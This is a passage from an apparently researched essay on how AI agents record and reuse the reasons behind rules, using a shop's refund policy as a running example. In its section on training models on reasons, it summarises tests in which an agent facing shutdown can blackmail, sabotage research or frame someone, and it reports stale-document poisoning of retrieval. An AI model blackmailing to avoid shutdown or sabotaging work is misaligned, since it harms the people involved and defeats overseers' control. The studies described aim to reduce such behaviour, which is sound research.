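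This also avoids one of the delivery problems from the previous section. The agent looks up reasons by file, so it can find an explanation that shares no words with its task.

Stetsenko claims that the reasons cannot become inconsistent with the code, because Git stores the message and the change as a single permanent object. That is true of the change itself, but a constraint can describe something outside the project. If the login service later offers a way to inspect tokens, the first entry in the table will become false, but the commit will still contain it.

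Stetsenko also replies to several objections. Developers may resent the extra work, but an agent already has the context of a decision when it commits, so the developer only has to review what it writes. Stetsenko concedes that careless reviewers could let poor records through. Stetsenko also argues that larger context windows will not make such records unnecessary, because no window can recover information that nobody wrote down. On trust, Stetsenko claims only that a fixed format makes the quality of records easier to audit. For decisions that affect a whole system, Stetsenko recommends ADRs.

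The reply about extra work is hard to reconcile with the one about context windows, where Stetsenko says that rejected alternatives and outside constraints exist only in the author's mind. If a developer tells an agent what to build but not why, the agent has no reasons to record. The developer then has to supply them, which is the work Lore was supposed to remove. A later section covers whether agents record reasons accurately.

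Lore proposes an experiment but does not report having run one. Two teams would work on the same project for six months, one using Lore and the other using ordinary commit messages. The experiment would compare how often agents succeed, how long they take to reach a correct solution, how often they propose approaches that were already rejected, and how many rounds of review their work needs. With only one team in each condition, any difference in results could come from the teams rather than from Lore.

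### What a record needs besides reasons

Lore has no field for who had the authority to make a decision. This may not matter to a small team that revisits its own choices. But an agent reads text from many sources, and a manager's ruling can look much like an earlier agent's guess.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, a preprint from November, asks what a record must contain if people who took no part in a decision are going to rely on it. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things:

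- explain why the decision came out as it did;
- tell what the decision may and may not be relied on for;
- reach the same decision again from the same material, or see exactly why that isn't possible;
- challenge it.

Brandes derives ten questions from these uses by considering what a reader could no longer do if the record left each one unanswered. Four concern the reasoning: what someone claimed, why the matter was unsettled, what material the decision used, and which rule applied and how. The other six cover who or what decided, what the result was and where and how long it holds, what it does not establish, what must stay true, whether anyone can repeat the decision, and where and on what grounds to challenge it.

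In one of Brandes's invented cases, a company approves an image for a campaign, but the licence covers only the campaign's own web page, in three countries, for six months. A colleague who sees only the status "released" could easily put the image in a paid advertisement. According to Brandes, IBIS, QOC and ADRs have no place to record the authority behind a decision, its scope, its limits or a way to challenge it.

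Adding fields for these things doesn't ensure that anyone fills them in properly. Brandes tested a format with a section for each of the ten questions and found that the software's basic check accepted a record in which all 19 answer fields were blank. Stricter checks caught the blanks but missed a record that falsely described a disputed decision as unanimous. Brandes argues that no check could catch this by reading only the record. Detecting it requires another source, such as a log that the decision-maker didn't write.

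Published records have similar gaps. European Union law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and a public database collects these statements. Brandes examined 25 of them, each from a different platform. The form has a field for why the content broke the rule, but in 18 statements no free text explained this. One platform entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts of the case. A language model graded the statements, a separate language-model agent reviewed the grades, and Brandes then checked them. No independent person did any grading. Brandes also did not test whether either people or agents benefit from a fuller record.

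### The refund rule with its record

The shop's policy contains this sentence:

> Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval.

A full record of the same decision could combine the parts of an ADR with Fowler's additions and the questions from Brandes.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Title and status | Manager's approval for large refunds. Accepted 3 March 2025. |
| Decided by | The shop's managers, at their monthly meeting. |
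| Question | How can we limit losses from fraudulent refunds? We had two workable checks and had to choose. |
| Evidence | The payment provider's terms, and our list of past fraud cases. |
| Decision | A manager approves the refund before payment if the total refunded on one claim exceeds $200, in however many payments. |
| Reasons | We cannot get a completed refund back, and fraud is concentrated in large refunds. |
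| Rejected | Holding every refund for two days. This would delay payment to the many honest customers with small claims. |
| Consequences | Customers with large claims wait longer, and managers spend time on approvals. |
| Scope | All customer claims, whether a person or the agent handles them, until we replace this decision. |
| Does not establish | That a claim of $200 or less is genuine. |
| Reconsider if | The provider makes refunds reversible, or fraud moves to small refunds. |
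| Repeatability and confidence | The $200 figure was a judgment, and nobody can calculate it from the evidence. Medium confidence. |
| Challenge | Report a changed premise to the payments manager. Keep applying the rule until the managers decide. |

The decision entry rules out the two $150 payments on one claim. Under the last entry, an agent that learns the provider has changed its terms should report the change and leave the rule in force. But the record doesn't ensure that anyone will connect the provider's announcement with this rule.

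A better-worded rule would have prevented the split refund, even with no reasons recorded: "Refunds totalling more than $200 on one claim need a manager's approval." The case for recording reasons therefore rests on situations that the managers didn't foresee. Suppose the customer files two separate claims of $150 for the same order. The improved rule allows both refunds. An agent with the full record would know that the shop can't recover the money and that large refunds attract fraud, so it would have grounds to ask a manager first. A later section covers experiments on whether agents act on such grounds.

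## Third view: a stored conclusion needs links to its premises

Suppose the provider makes refunds reversible and announces it in an email to the shop's accountant. The full record includes an instruction to reconsider the rule in this case, but the accountant isn't thinking about the refund policy, and the email never reaches the agent that handles refunds.

Other documents depend on the rule. The shop's help page tells customers with claims above $200 to allow an extra day, because a manager has to approve those claims. The page doesn't mention the provider, so even someone who connected the email with the rule might overlook the page.

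People who hold the third view want the store to contain dependency links, so that a program can start from a failed premise and find everything that depends on it. This is hard to do with prose, which often leaves the structure of the reasoning unclear. The managers' record lists both premises of the rule but doesn't show whether the rule needs both or whether either is enough. The provider's announcement undermines the rule only if it needs both premises.

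A language model could reread every record whenever new information arrives, which no program could do when researchers first worked on this problem. But the computation required would grow with the number of records, and the model would have to find the connection again each time.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a way of storing such links, which he called a truth maintenance system. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives a simplified description. A separate program does the reasoning and reports each inference to the system. The system records each statement as a node and each inference as a justification, which consists of an IN list, an OUT list and a conclusion.

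The system labels each node "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A justification is valid if every node on its IN list is in and every node on its OUT list is out. The conclusion of every valid justification must be in, and every node that is in must have a non-circular chain of valid justifications. A node that is out lacks support, but it may still be true.

The refund rule and the help page need four justifications.

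| Justification | IN list | OUT list | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | empty | A: The provider has made refunds reversible | B: Completed refunds cannot be reversed |
| J2 | empty | empty | C: Fraud is concentrated in large refunds |
| J3 | B, C | empty | D: Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval |
| J4 | D | empty | E: Customers with claims above $200 should allow an extra day |

J2 has nothing on either list, so C is in unconditionally. J1 makes B an assumption, which stays in for as long as A is out. At the start A has no justification and is out, while the other four nodes are in. When the provider's announcement arrives, someone enters it as a justification for A with both lists empty, and the system relabels the nodes that depend on it:

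1. A changes from out to in.
2. J1 has A on its OUT list, so J1 is no longer valid. B has no other justification and goes out.
3. J3 needs B, so J3 fails too. D has no other justification and goes out.
4. J4 needs D, so E goes out.

C keeps its label because nothing connects it to A. The system has found the help page without anyone having to remember it.

Suppose the shop's insurer also requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200. The store gains a node F for this requirement, a justification that makes F a premise, and a justification J6 that leads from F to D. When the announcement arrives, B goes out and J3 fails as before, but J6 is still valid, so D and E stay in.

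| Node | Before the announcement | After, without the insurer | After, with the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refunds now reversible | out | in | in |
| B: refunds cannot be reversed | in | out | out |
| C: fraud in large refunds | in | in | in |
| D: approval above $200 | in | out | in |
| E: allow an extra day | in | out | in |

The rule is still in place, but for a different reason. A manager who wants to raise the limit and asks why it exists will now be sent to the insurer.

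J3 also makes clear that the rule needs both B and C, because it puts them on one IN list. The prose record left this open. If the managers thought fraud alone was reason enough, the store would instead hold a separate justification from C to D, and D would stay in without any insurer.

The ban on circular support would matter in a store that agents write to. Suppose an agent writes a note that managers approve all large refunds, citing the policy, and someone later revises the policy to cite that note as established practice. Without the insurer, the announcement would leave the policy and the note supported only by each other, and Doyle's system would label both "out".

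### Comparing several sets of assumptions

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time. If the managers wanted to compare their current provider with one that can reverse refunds, they would have to relabel the store for each option in turn. *An Assumption-based TMS* (De Kleer, 1986) describes this limit in programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works, and it has to hold several contradictory predictions at once to find which assumption is wrong.

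De Kleer's version gives each node a label that lists the sets of assumptions from which the node follows. It keeps only the smallest consistent sets, since whatever follows from a set also follows from any consistent larger one. Let b stand for "refunds cannot be reversed", c for "fraud is concentrated in large refunds" and f for "the insurer requires approval". The approval rule then has the label

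{ {b, c}, {f} }

The program counts the rule as supported in a situation if the assumptions of that situation include one of these sets. Let r stand for "refunds can be reversed". With the new provider and the insurer, the shop's assumptions are {r, c, f}, which include {f}, so the rule has support. Without the insurer, they are {r, c}, which include neither set, so it has none. The managers get both answers without relabelling anything.

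The system also records combinations that lead to a contradiction, which de Kleer calls nogoods. The shop can't both hold every refund for two days (h) and pay small claims immediately (s), so {h, s} is a nogood. An agent that proposed the two-day hold would see this conflict right away. If the managers later stopped paying small claims immediately, the nogood would no longer rule out the hold, and it would be worth discussing again. A note that only labeled the hold "rejected" would still rule it out after that change.

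These records also prevent repeated work. De Kleer describes a puzzle with three two-way choices, each leading to a slow calculation. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations. A program that backs up to its most recent choice after each failure needs 14, but de Kleer counts eight of those as easily avoidable. Some repeat a calculation the program has already done, and others test a combination that an earlier contradiction should have excluded.

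The disadvantage is that n assumptions can combine in 2ⁿ ways, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions. De Kleer recommends the system for tasks that involve exploring many of the possible solutions, and warns that making it stop at one takes extra work. An agent deciding a single refund needs only the current answer, so Doyle's version would probably be enough.

### Rechecking the reasons before reusing a solution

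Carbonell (1983) applied dependency links to the reuse of whole solutions. His earlier program, ARIES, found the solution to a similar old problem and altered a copy piece by piece until it solved the new one. This worked for algebra problems and route planning, but it works badly when similar problems have solutions that look different.

Carbonell (1985), in *Derivational Analogy*, illustrates this with quicksort, which picks one item, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each group in the same way. A programmer who has written quicksort in Pascal now needs it in Lisp. Translating the program line by line gives a poor Lisp program, but many of the decisions behind the Pascal version still apply. The programmer can keep the strategy of dividing the items, reconsider whether to store them in arrays or lists, and keep any later choice that didn't depend on using arrays.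 Carbonell calls this derivational analogy because it reuses the derivation of a solution instead of the solution.

For this to work, the solver has to store much more than the result. For each decision, it records the alternatives it rejected, its reasons, and links from those reasons to the facts of the problem or to earlier decisions. For each dead end, it records why the path looked promising and why it failed, but not the steps in between. It also records assumptions that could change without notice, such as the cooperation of another agent.

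The solver starts a new problem as usual and retrieves an old derivation if its opening steps match the ones the solver has just taken. Carbonell prefers matching steps to comparing problem descriptions, which is roughly what similarity search does.

The solver then goes through the old derivation one step at a time, keeping each step whose reasons still hold. If a reason has failed, the solver checks whether something in the new situation justifies the same step. If so, it stores the new justification. If not, it has to reconsider the step.

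Suppose the shop opens a branch abroad, where its payment provider can reverse refunds. Copying the policy would keep the approval step, whereas replaying the derivation would mean checking whether each reason behind the policy still holds. The managers decided to check large refunds because that is where the fraud was, which may well be true abroad. They decided to check before paying because they couldn't get the money back, but the branch can. They added up all payments on a claim because a customer could otherwise split a refund, and this reason applies whether the check comes before or after payment. The branch might therefore pay at once and review any claim whose total exceeds the limit.

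Carbonell compares the two methods to two people writing the Lisp program. One has the Pascal code but has never programmed quicksort, and the other wrote the Pascal version. The comparison is persuasive for programming, but Carbonell argues mainly from principle in the 1983 paper and gives no experimental results for derivational analogy.

### The case for forgetting reasons

Doyle's system follows a foundations theory of belief, under which an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. Under the rival coherence theory, an agent may keep any belief that fits with its other beliefs, however it acquired that belief. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986). Doyle reports that Harman cited experiments in which people rarely remembered the reasons for their beliefs and often kept a belief after the original evidence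 for it had been discredited. Harman thought this was reasonable. Under his principle of conservatism, a person may keep a belief until there is a special reason to give it up.

Harman also held that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities, and he used this principle to argue that they needn't believe everything that follows from their beliefs (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022, *In Defense of Clutter*). Storing justifications raises a similar worry. Someone who kept the grounds for every belief would have to remember far more grounds than beliefs, and most of those grounds would never matter again.

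Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave the coherence side a formal theory in 1985, now called AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K, usually one that contains everything that follows from its members. Expansion, K + a, adds the belief a and its consequences. Contraction, K ÷ a, removes a and enough other beliefs that a no longer follows from the rest. Revision, K ∗ a, adds a and keeps the set consistent. It combines the other two operations, where ¬a means "not a":

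K ∗ a = (K ÷ ¬a) + a

When the shop learns that refunds are reversible, it drops the belief that they aren't and then adds the new one. The formula for this revision contains no justifications. AGM requires only that the agent lose as little as possible, and an approval rule doesn't contradict the belief that refunds are reversible, so the shop may keep the rule.

There is usually more than one way to make a small change, so AGM ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up, which it calls epistemic entrenchment. In a 1990 paper that Doyle answers, Gärdenfors argued that this ranking can do much of the work of reasons. Let b be "refunds cannot be reversed" and d the approval rule. When the shop gives up b, the rule survives exactly if

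b < b ∨ d

which means that the shop is more attached to "b or d" than to b. "B or d" is logically the same as "if refunds can be reversed, the rule still applies." So the ranking does contain the information about what depends on what, but in a form that few managers would think to write down.

Doyle replies that nobody has found a satisfactory way to derive reasons from such a ranking. The definition Gärdenfors discussed counts one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first always means giving up the second. This fails when a belief has two independent reasons. If the shop has both the fraud argument and the insurer's requirement, and is equally attached to each, it would keep the rule after giving up either one, so the definition counts neither as a reason for the rule.

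Gärdenfors also argued that tracking the sources of beliefs takes a great deal of effort and brings little benefit, because people rarely withdraw a justification, so most beliefs stay justified. By this argument, the shop's managers would lose interest in most policies before any premise failed, so linking every policy to its premises would be wasted effort.

### Is it worth keeping the links?

Doyle answers the psychological point by saying that a computer system doesn't have to reason as people do, and that people might prefer one that doesn't. He also shows that his system can represent Harman's conservatism. For any belief, the store can hold a justification with an empty IN list and "someone has directly challenged this belief" on its OUT list. The system then keeps the belief until someone directly challenges it, even if the original grounds no longer hold.

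The shop could use both kinds of justification. One node would record that the agent applies the approval rule, and it would go out only when the managers withdrew the rule. Another would record that the reasons for the rule still hold, and it would go out when the provider made its announcement. The agent would then keep asking for approval while the managers received a notice to review the rule, as the last entry in the full record specifies.

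Doyle points out that Gärdenfors did not analyse computing time. Relabelling takes time that grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved if no justification has an OUT list, but the time can grow exponentially if some do. Revision with a fixed ranking can also take exponential time, and changing the ranking adds to that. Doyle is defending his own system, and he admits that he has no precise figure for how long changing a ranking takes, but the comparison undermines the claim that forgetting reasons saves computation.

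The case for keeping records is even stronger for AI agents. Harman was writing about human memory, whereas an agent can keep justifications on disk and load only those it needs. An agent starting a new session also has only what is in the store, while a manager who has forgotten why the limit exists may still remember a bad month of fraud when the provider's email arrives.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, a preprint by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), gives a worked example. One project's code has a probability of 1/2 of being finished, and another project's audit receipt has a probability of 1/2 of being valid. A joint release needs both finished code and a valid receipt. The penalty is 1/4 for a wrong entry about the code or the receipt, and 1/2 for a wrong entry about the release. An agent has stored the correct status of all three when a notice arrives that invalidates the receipt.

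- If the agent changes nothing, its expected loss is 1/4.
- If it corrects the receipt and the release that depended on it, the loss is zero.
- If it resets both projects, the expected loss is 1/8, because half the time it repeats finished work.

The numbers come from an invented case, but the choice between them is familiar. To make the repair that takes the least work, the agent has to know that the release, but not the code, depended on the receipt.

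Storage is only part of the cost, however. Someone has to write each link and keep it correct. A link is worth having if

cost of the link < p × q × L

where p is the chance that the premise fails while the conclusion is in use, q is the chance that the link then leads to a correction, and L is the loss it prevents. Gärdenfors was in effect arguing that p is small. Agents may reduce the cost on the left by writing links as they work.

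The value of q depends on practical problems that these systems had from the beginning. In the workshop report *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, Paulokat (1992) contrasts the theoretical promise of reason maintenance with the many problems developers had connecting it to working programs. De Kleer blamed some of the trouble on programs that made decisions without reporting them to the truth maintenance system. A language model could easily do the same by relying on something it learned in training or read earlier in the session and recording only part of its grounds.

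Truth maintenance systems also treat each node as a symbol without interpreting its meaning. Someone has to recognise that the provider's email, which might say only "merchants may now recall payouts within 30 days", makes node A true. Language models can attempt this, and several systems from 2026 rely on them for it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe one of these as a truth maintenance system for agent memory, although its tests supplied the dependency links in advance.

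## Fourth view: understanding has to be built or trained, not looked up

Suppose the shop has done everything the first three views recommend. The agent has the rule and its full record in its context window, with the rule linked to its premises. Then a customer with a damaged order asks for $300 in store credit instead of money. The record covers refunds but doesn't mention credit. A manager would probably see at once that the shop can cancel unspent credit, so the worry about irreversible payments hardly applies. The agent can read the same reason in the record, but it still has to notice what that implies for this request.

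The managers could add a sentence about store credit, but the next customer might ask for a $300 replacement. On the fourth view, no amount of writing solves this, because understanding a rule means being able to handle cases nobody listed. People gain that ability by working on the problem, and a language model may gain it in training.

### What Naur meant by a theory

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made an influential version of this argument in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build as they work, which he called their theory of the program, and that the code and its documentation are secondary.

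Naur borrowed this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Ryle argued that this ability can't consist of following rules, since people can follow a rule well or badly. If following it well meant obeying further rules, those would need rules of their own, and so on.

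Naur's example is Newton's mechanics. To have the theory, a student must not only know that force equals mass times acceleration but also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise similar cases. Naur claims that nobody can state the criteria for this kind of similarity, just as nobody can state the criteria for recognising a face or a tune.

He lists three things that programmers with a theory can do and documents can't do for them:

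- They can say which part of the world each part of the program deals with, and why the program leaves the rest out.
- They can justify each part of the program. A justification may cite a design rule or a calculation, but someone had to judge that the rule or calculation was relevant.
- They can fit a new demand into the program, because they see how it resembles something the program already does.

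The request for store credit calls for the last of these. Someone has to decide whether credit is enough like a refund, and the record contains no criteria for deciding.

### The compiler and the monitoring system

Naur supports the argument with two cases. One concerns a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler for one language, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B arranged to get the annotated code, full documentation, written design discussions, and personal advice from group A.

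Group B sent its design proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had ignored facilities the compiler already had, even though the documentation covered them at length, and proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. Group A spotted the problem instantly each time and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With this help, group B got the compiler it wanted.

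The lasting damage came later, when other programmers in group B's organisation took over the compiler without advice from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The manufacturer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time since the design stage. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at customers' sites had documentation and full guidance from the manufacturer, but they regularly misunderstood the documentation and ran into problems that the fault-finders could easily clear up.

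Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. New programmers have to learn the theory by working closely with people who already have it, as a student learns an instrument. He calls it "strictly impossible" to recover a theory from documentation alone, and would rather have a new team discard the code and solve the problem from scratch. But he also makes a weaker claim, which is easier to defend, that an attempt at recovery would be costly and might produce a different theory from the original.

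The compiler case doesn't establish the stronger claim. The documentation did describe the facilities that group B overlooked, so this was a failure to use a record, and a well-timed reminder might have prevented it. Group A also gave its advice in words, but unlike the documents, it could look at a particular proposal and respond to it. Both cases are anecdotes, drawn from Naur's own experience or from people he had spoken to. Other causes, such as tight deadlines, could explain ten years of bad patches. Naur complained that nobody seemed to have tested programming methods in satisfactory controlled experiments, and his own view has the same weakness.

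### Can a coding agent have a theory?

If Naur is right, an agent that starts every session with an empty context window is in a worse position than group B. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) takes his argument to imply that the model has no way to learn the theory, so the programmer remains entirely responsible for it. The paper, which presents a tool for literate programming (writing a program as a text for people to read), also describes the opposing view that well-written prose conveys such a theory very effectively.

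*Knowledge as Code* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Naur. Coding agents retain nothing between sessions, so the theory must exist outside them, and the paper argues that code is the main place for it. Other people can inspect, run and check code, unlike a theory in a programmer's head. But agents' need for an external theory doesn't show that code can hold all of it. A payment program that enforces the $200 limit would state the rule exactly but leave out the reason for it.

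Agents differ from the newcomers Naur had in mind. An agent can read a large amount of code and documentation in minutes, and its training has already covered many other programs. Rebuilding a theory, which Naur described as difficult, frustrating and slow, may therefore take an agent little time or effort. However, it has to do this again in every session, and it may end up with a different theory each time. Later sections discuss how much of a theory survives in notes between agents, and whether a full work history preserves more.

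### Records lose their context

Research on how organisations remember things supports a milder version of the view. *Considering an Organization's Memory* (Ackerman and Halverson, 1998) is based on 18 months of fieldwork at a telephone helpline that answered employees' questions about benefits and personnel policies at a Silicon Valley company. The helpline staff used databases, manuals and sticky notes, and also relied heavily on one another.

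Their later article, *Reexamining Organizational Memory* (2000), analyses a very simple call in which someone, such as a mortgage lender, wants to confirm that a person works for the company. The helpline worker, whom the article calls Joan, types the details into a call log, copies them onto scrap paper, walks to a shared terminal and looks up the employee's record. She then reads the start date and job classification to the caller. The article counts nine different memories even in this call, including the phone system's record of who was free.

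Joan does not know how the payroll group created the employee's record or whether there are problems with the person's employment. She assumes the record is good enough for this purpose. Part of her skill is choosing the right source, because the company has three databases that differ in accuracy. The caller knows even less than Joan and writes the answer into another organisation's files.

At each step the record loses some of its context. Ackerman and Halverson consider this unavoidable, because a record that several groups share can contain only enough detail for all of them to understand it. Anyone who reuses the record must therefore supply a new context, by working out what it means for their own purpose. If they can't, the record is close to useless. The writer can help by anticipating how people will use it, but this also takes judgement. Joan, for example, put few details in her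 call log because she expected nobody to read it again.

Similarly, Lutters and Ackerman found in a field study of technical support for aircraft that the records of repair requests had no fixed interpretation and that people continually reinterpreted them.

The helpline study covers one workplace, and the article presents one call in detail. It also doesn't support the idea that records can't carry knowledge, since Joan answered the question correctly and the article emphasizes that people do reuse such memories. It does imply that the shop's record of the refund rule will never be complete for every later use. "Fraud is concentrated in large refunds" meant something fairly precise to managers who had just read the list of fraud cases, but an agent has to guess whether it covers store credit, which may not have existed when the managers met.

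### Training a model on reasons

In machine learning, the fourth view is that developers should use training to make a reason part of how a model behaves, because a model may read a reason or even state one without acting on it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that language models often fail to follow principles they have stated themselves. It also reports that models trained to act on their stated rules followed them better, without refusing legitimate requests more often.

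The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to stop the company's models from using unethical means to reach their goals in three fictional tests. In one, a model acting as an agent reads emails revealing that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, and it can then try blackmail. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

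The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. This had little effect, even though the scenarios closely resembled the tests. They then generated new responses to the scenarios with added instructions to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the responses, which contained more reasoning about ethics and values.

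| Training data | Approximate size | Misaligned actions in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with more reasoning about values | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the main evidence that reasons matter in training. Filtering all the datasets to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the drop. But the researchers had generated new responses, which could differ in other ways, such as being more cautious or deferential. A cleaner test would train one model on a set of responses and another on the same responses with the reasoning deleted.

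The "difficult advice" dataset in the last row is less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security specialist at a power company asks whether to relax a rule that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network. The company adopted the rule after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to recommend a new threshold. It advises the user to find out exactly why the earlier response failed and whether the company has fixed the cause, and suggests allowing faster automatic action where the effects are small and easy to reverse. The shop's managers would want much the same thinking from their agent if it had to deal with an outdated refund limit.

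Training on this advice also improved the model's results on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training directly on scenarios like the tests did less to improve those results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

The quality of the advice mattered. To produce the dataset, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have added better reasons, but it may also have improved the advice, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that the dataset works by teaching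 ethical reasoning.

They also trained models on invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. In some of the stories, the narration explains why the characters act as they do. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. The models still gave different answers when asked what they believed and what Claude believed.

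Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cover a small set of situations, that most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Other companies might get different results with their own models.

### Reasons or just more detail?

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, tested a related method on an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B. The model receives a document, often called a model spec, that describes how it should behave and why. It invents dilemmas that test its understanding of the spec, answers them with the spec in view, and grades its own answers. The researchers then train it on the best answers. The training used only single chat exchanges, but it reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 79.1% to 3.8% in agent tests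 much like Anthropic's.

The researchers also varied the spec that the model saw when it wrote its answers. One version explained the values behind each principle, another replaced these explanations with more specific rules, and a third kept only the principles' titles. The version with only titles reduced misalignment less than the version with explanations, as the fourth view would predict. But the version with rules did about as well as the one with explanations, so the benefit may come from extra detail, whether or not that detail gives reasons. The explanations and rules came from earlier work by Li and colleagues (2026), who trained models on documents that give the reasons for desired behaviour.

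The trained model also depended on reasoning before it acted. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, it chose misaligned actions in 38.4% of runs, compared with 84.0% for the original model under the same condition. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than with reasoning on. When reasoning was on, the model often referred to particular sections of the spec. It seems to have been looking up a memorised document more than acting on changed instincts, which makes the distinction between training and retrieval less clear.

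*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) suggests another explanation for such gains. The researchers included conversations that called for beneficial behaviour in a model's training, and rewarded that behaviour. The model improved on a wide range of other tests. When they used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, it showed no significant improvement. The gains therefore depended on the reward, so rewarding good behaviour may produce broad improvements without training a model on explanations.

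### Training on a company's policy

All these experiments concern general values, such as honesty and respect for human decisions, which a developer might revise once a year, but the shop's policy can change in a week. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Illinois and Amazon, comes closer to the shop's problem. The model learns a company policy in training and later receives only an identifier for it, which saves space because real policies can run to about 50,000 tokens.

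The researchers generated artificial policies with layers of conditions. They trained models on paraphrases of the policies, questions and answers about them, and simulated situations, then on 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples. The table shows Qwen3-32B's success rates on the policies with the most complex conditions. The last row instead shows the score a language model gave to answers.

| Task | Policy in the prompt | Trained with 1,000 examples | Trained with 30,000 examples |
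|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the policy | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Follow a replacement policy | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Follow a partly changed policy | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Answer questions about the policy | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Training came close to matching the written policy only while the policy stayed the same. When the researchers gave the trained model a different policy, it almost always failed, although it isn't clear from the figures whether it was applying the old rules or making other mistakes. More examples also made the model better at following the policy but worse at answering questions about it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the worked examples taught it fixed solutions instead of an understanding of the rules. The model was learning to do the task while losing the ability to explain it, so it wasn't acquiring a theory in Ryle's sense.

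Results from an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, support the fourth view more strongly. It succeeded in only 1% of these tasks with the policy in its prompt, but in 85% after training on 30,000 examples. The model already had the text but needed training to use it. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, training raised Qwen3-32B's success rate slightly, from 27.0% to 28.7%, and cut the input text by a third. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and they trained the models on rules without the reasons behind them.

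For plain facts, retrieval from a clean index is more accurate than storing the facts in a model's parameters. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) compares the two methods on questions that a small model mostly couldn't answer unaided. The model answered 97% correctly when a keyword search supplied the best-matching sentence from a clean index, and 82% when the facts were stored in its parameters. A larger model answered 90% with stored facts. Storing the facts kept prompts to 75 tokens, compared with up to 827 for retrieval. Retrieval also did worse when the facts were in longer passages or when a question required several of them. Using both methods together gave 98 to 99% accuracy.

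An agent that retrieves documents can follow a change as soon as someone updates the text, but it can just as easily retrieve old text. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed. Outdated documents flipped 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even when the models weren't told to trust the document. With up-to-date documents, the models they tested followed the text in 97 to 100% of trials. A shop therefore has to keep its records current if its agent relies on retrieval, or retrain the agent after every change if it relies on training.

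The training example about the power company suggests a way to combine training with written reasons. The assistant examines the reason for a limit before it suggests any change, and it gets the facts about the earlier power cut from the user's message. If training on such examples gives a model the same habit, the shop could use that model and keep its own reasons as text. None of these studies tested whether training on ethical dilemmas makes a model better at using the recorded reasons for an ordinary business rule. The shop could test this by giving the full record and the request for store credit to the same model before and after such training.

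## Fifth view: agents need short rules and checks, not reasons

The request for $300 in store credit was difficult because the agent had to work out whether the refund rule applied. The shop could avoid this difficulty by setting the payment system to block any payment or credit over $200 without a manager's approval. It would then hardly matter what the agent understood about fraud.

On the fifth view, this is the better use of the shop's time. Agents need clear instructions and software that blocks violations, and the reasons can stay with the managers. Some earlier results fit this view. A more precise sentence would have prevented the split refund. One instruction about which source to follow, with no reasons attached, corrected most of the errors Xu and Wu measured with outdated context files. Legal philosophers also lend the view support, having long argued that a rule is useful only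 if people don't go back to its reasons in every case.

### Rules as reasons not to weigh the case again

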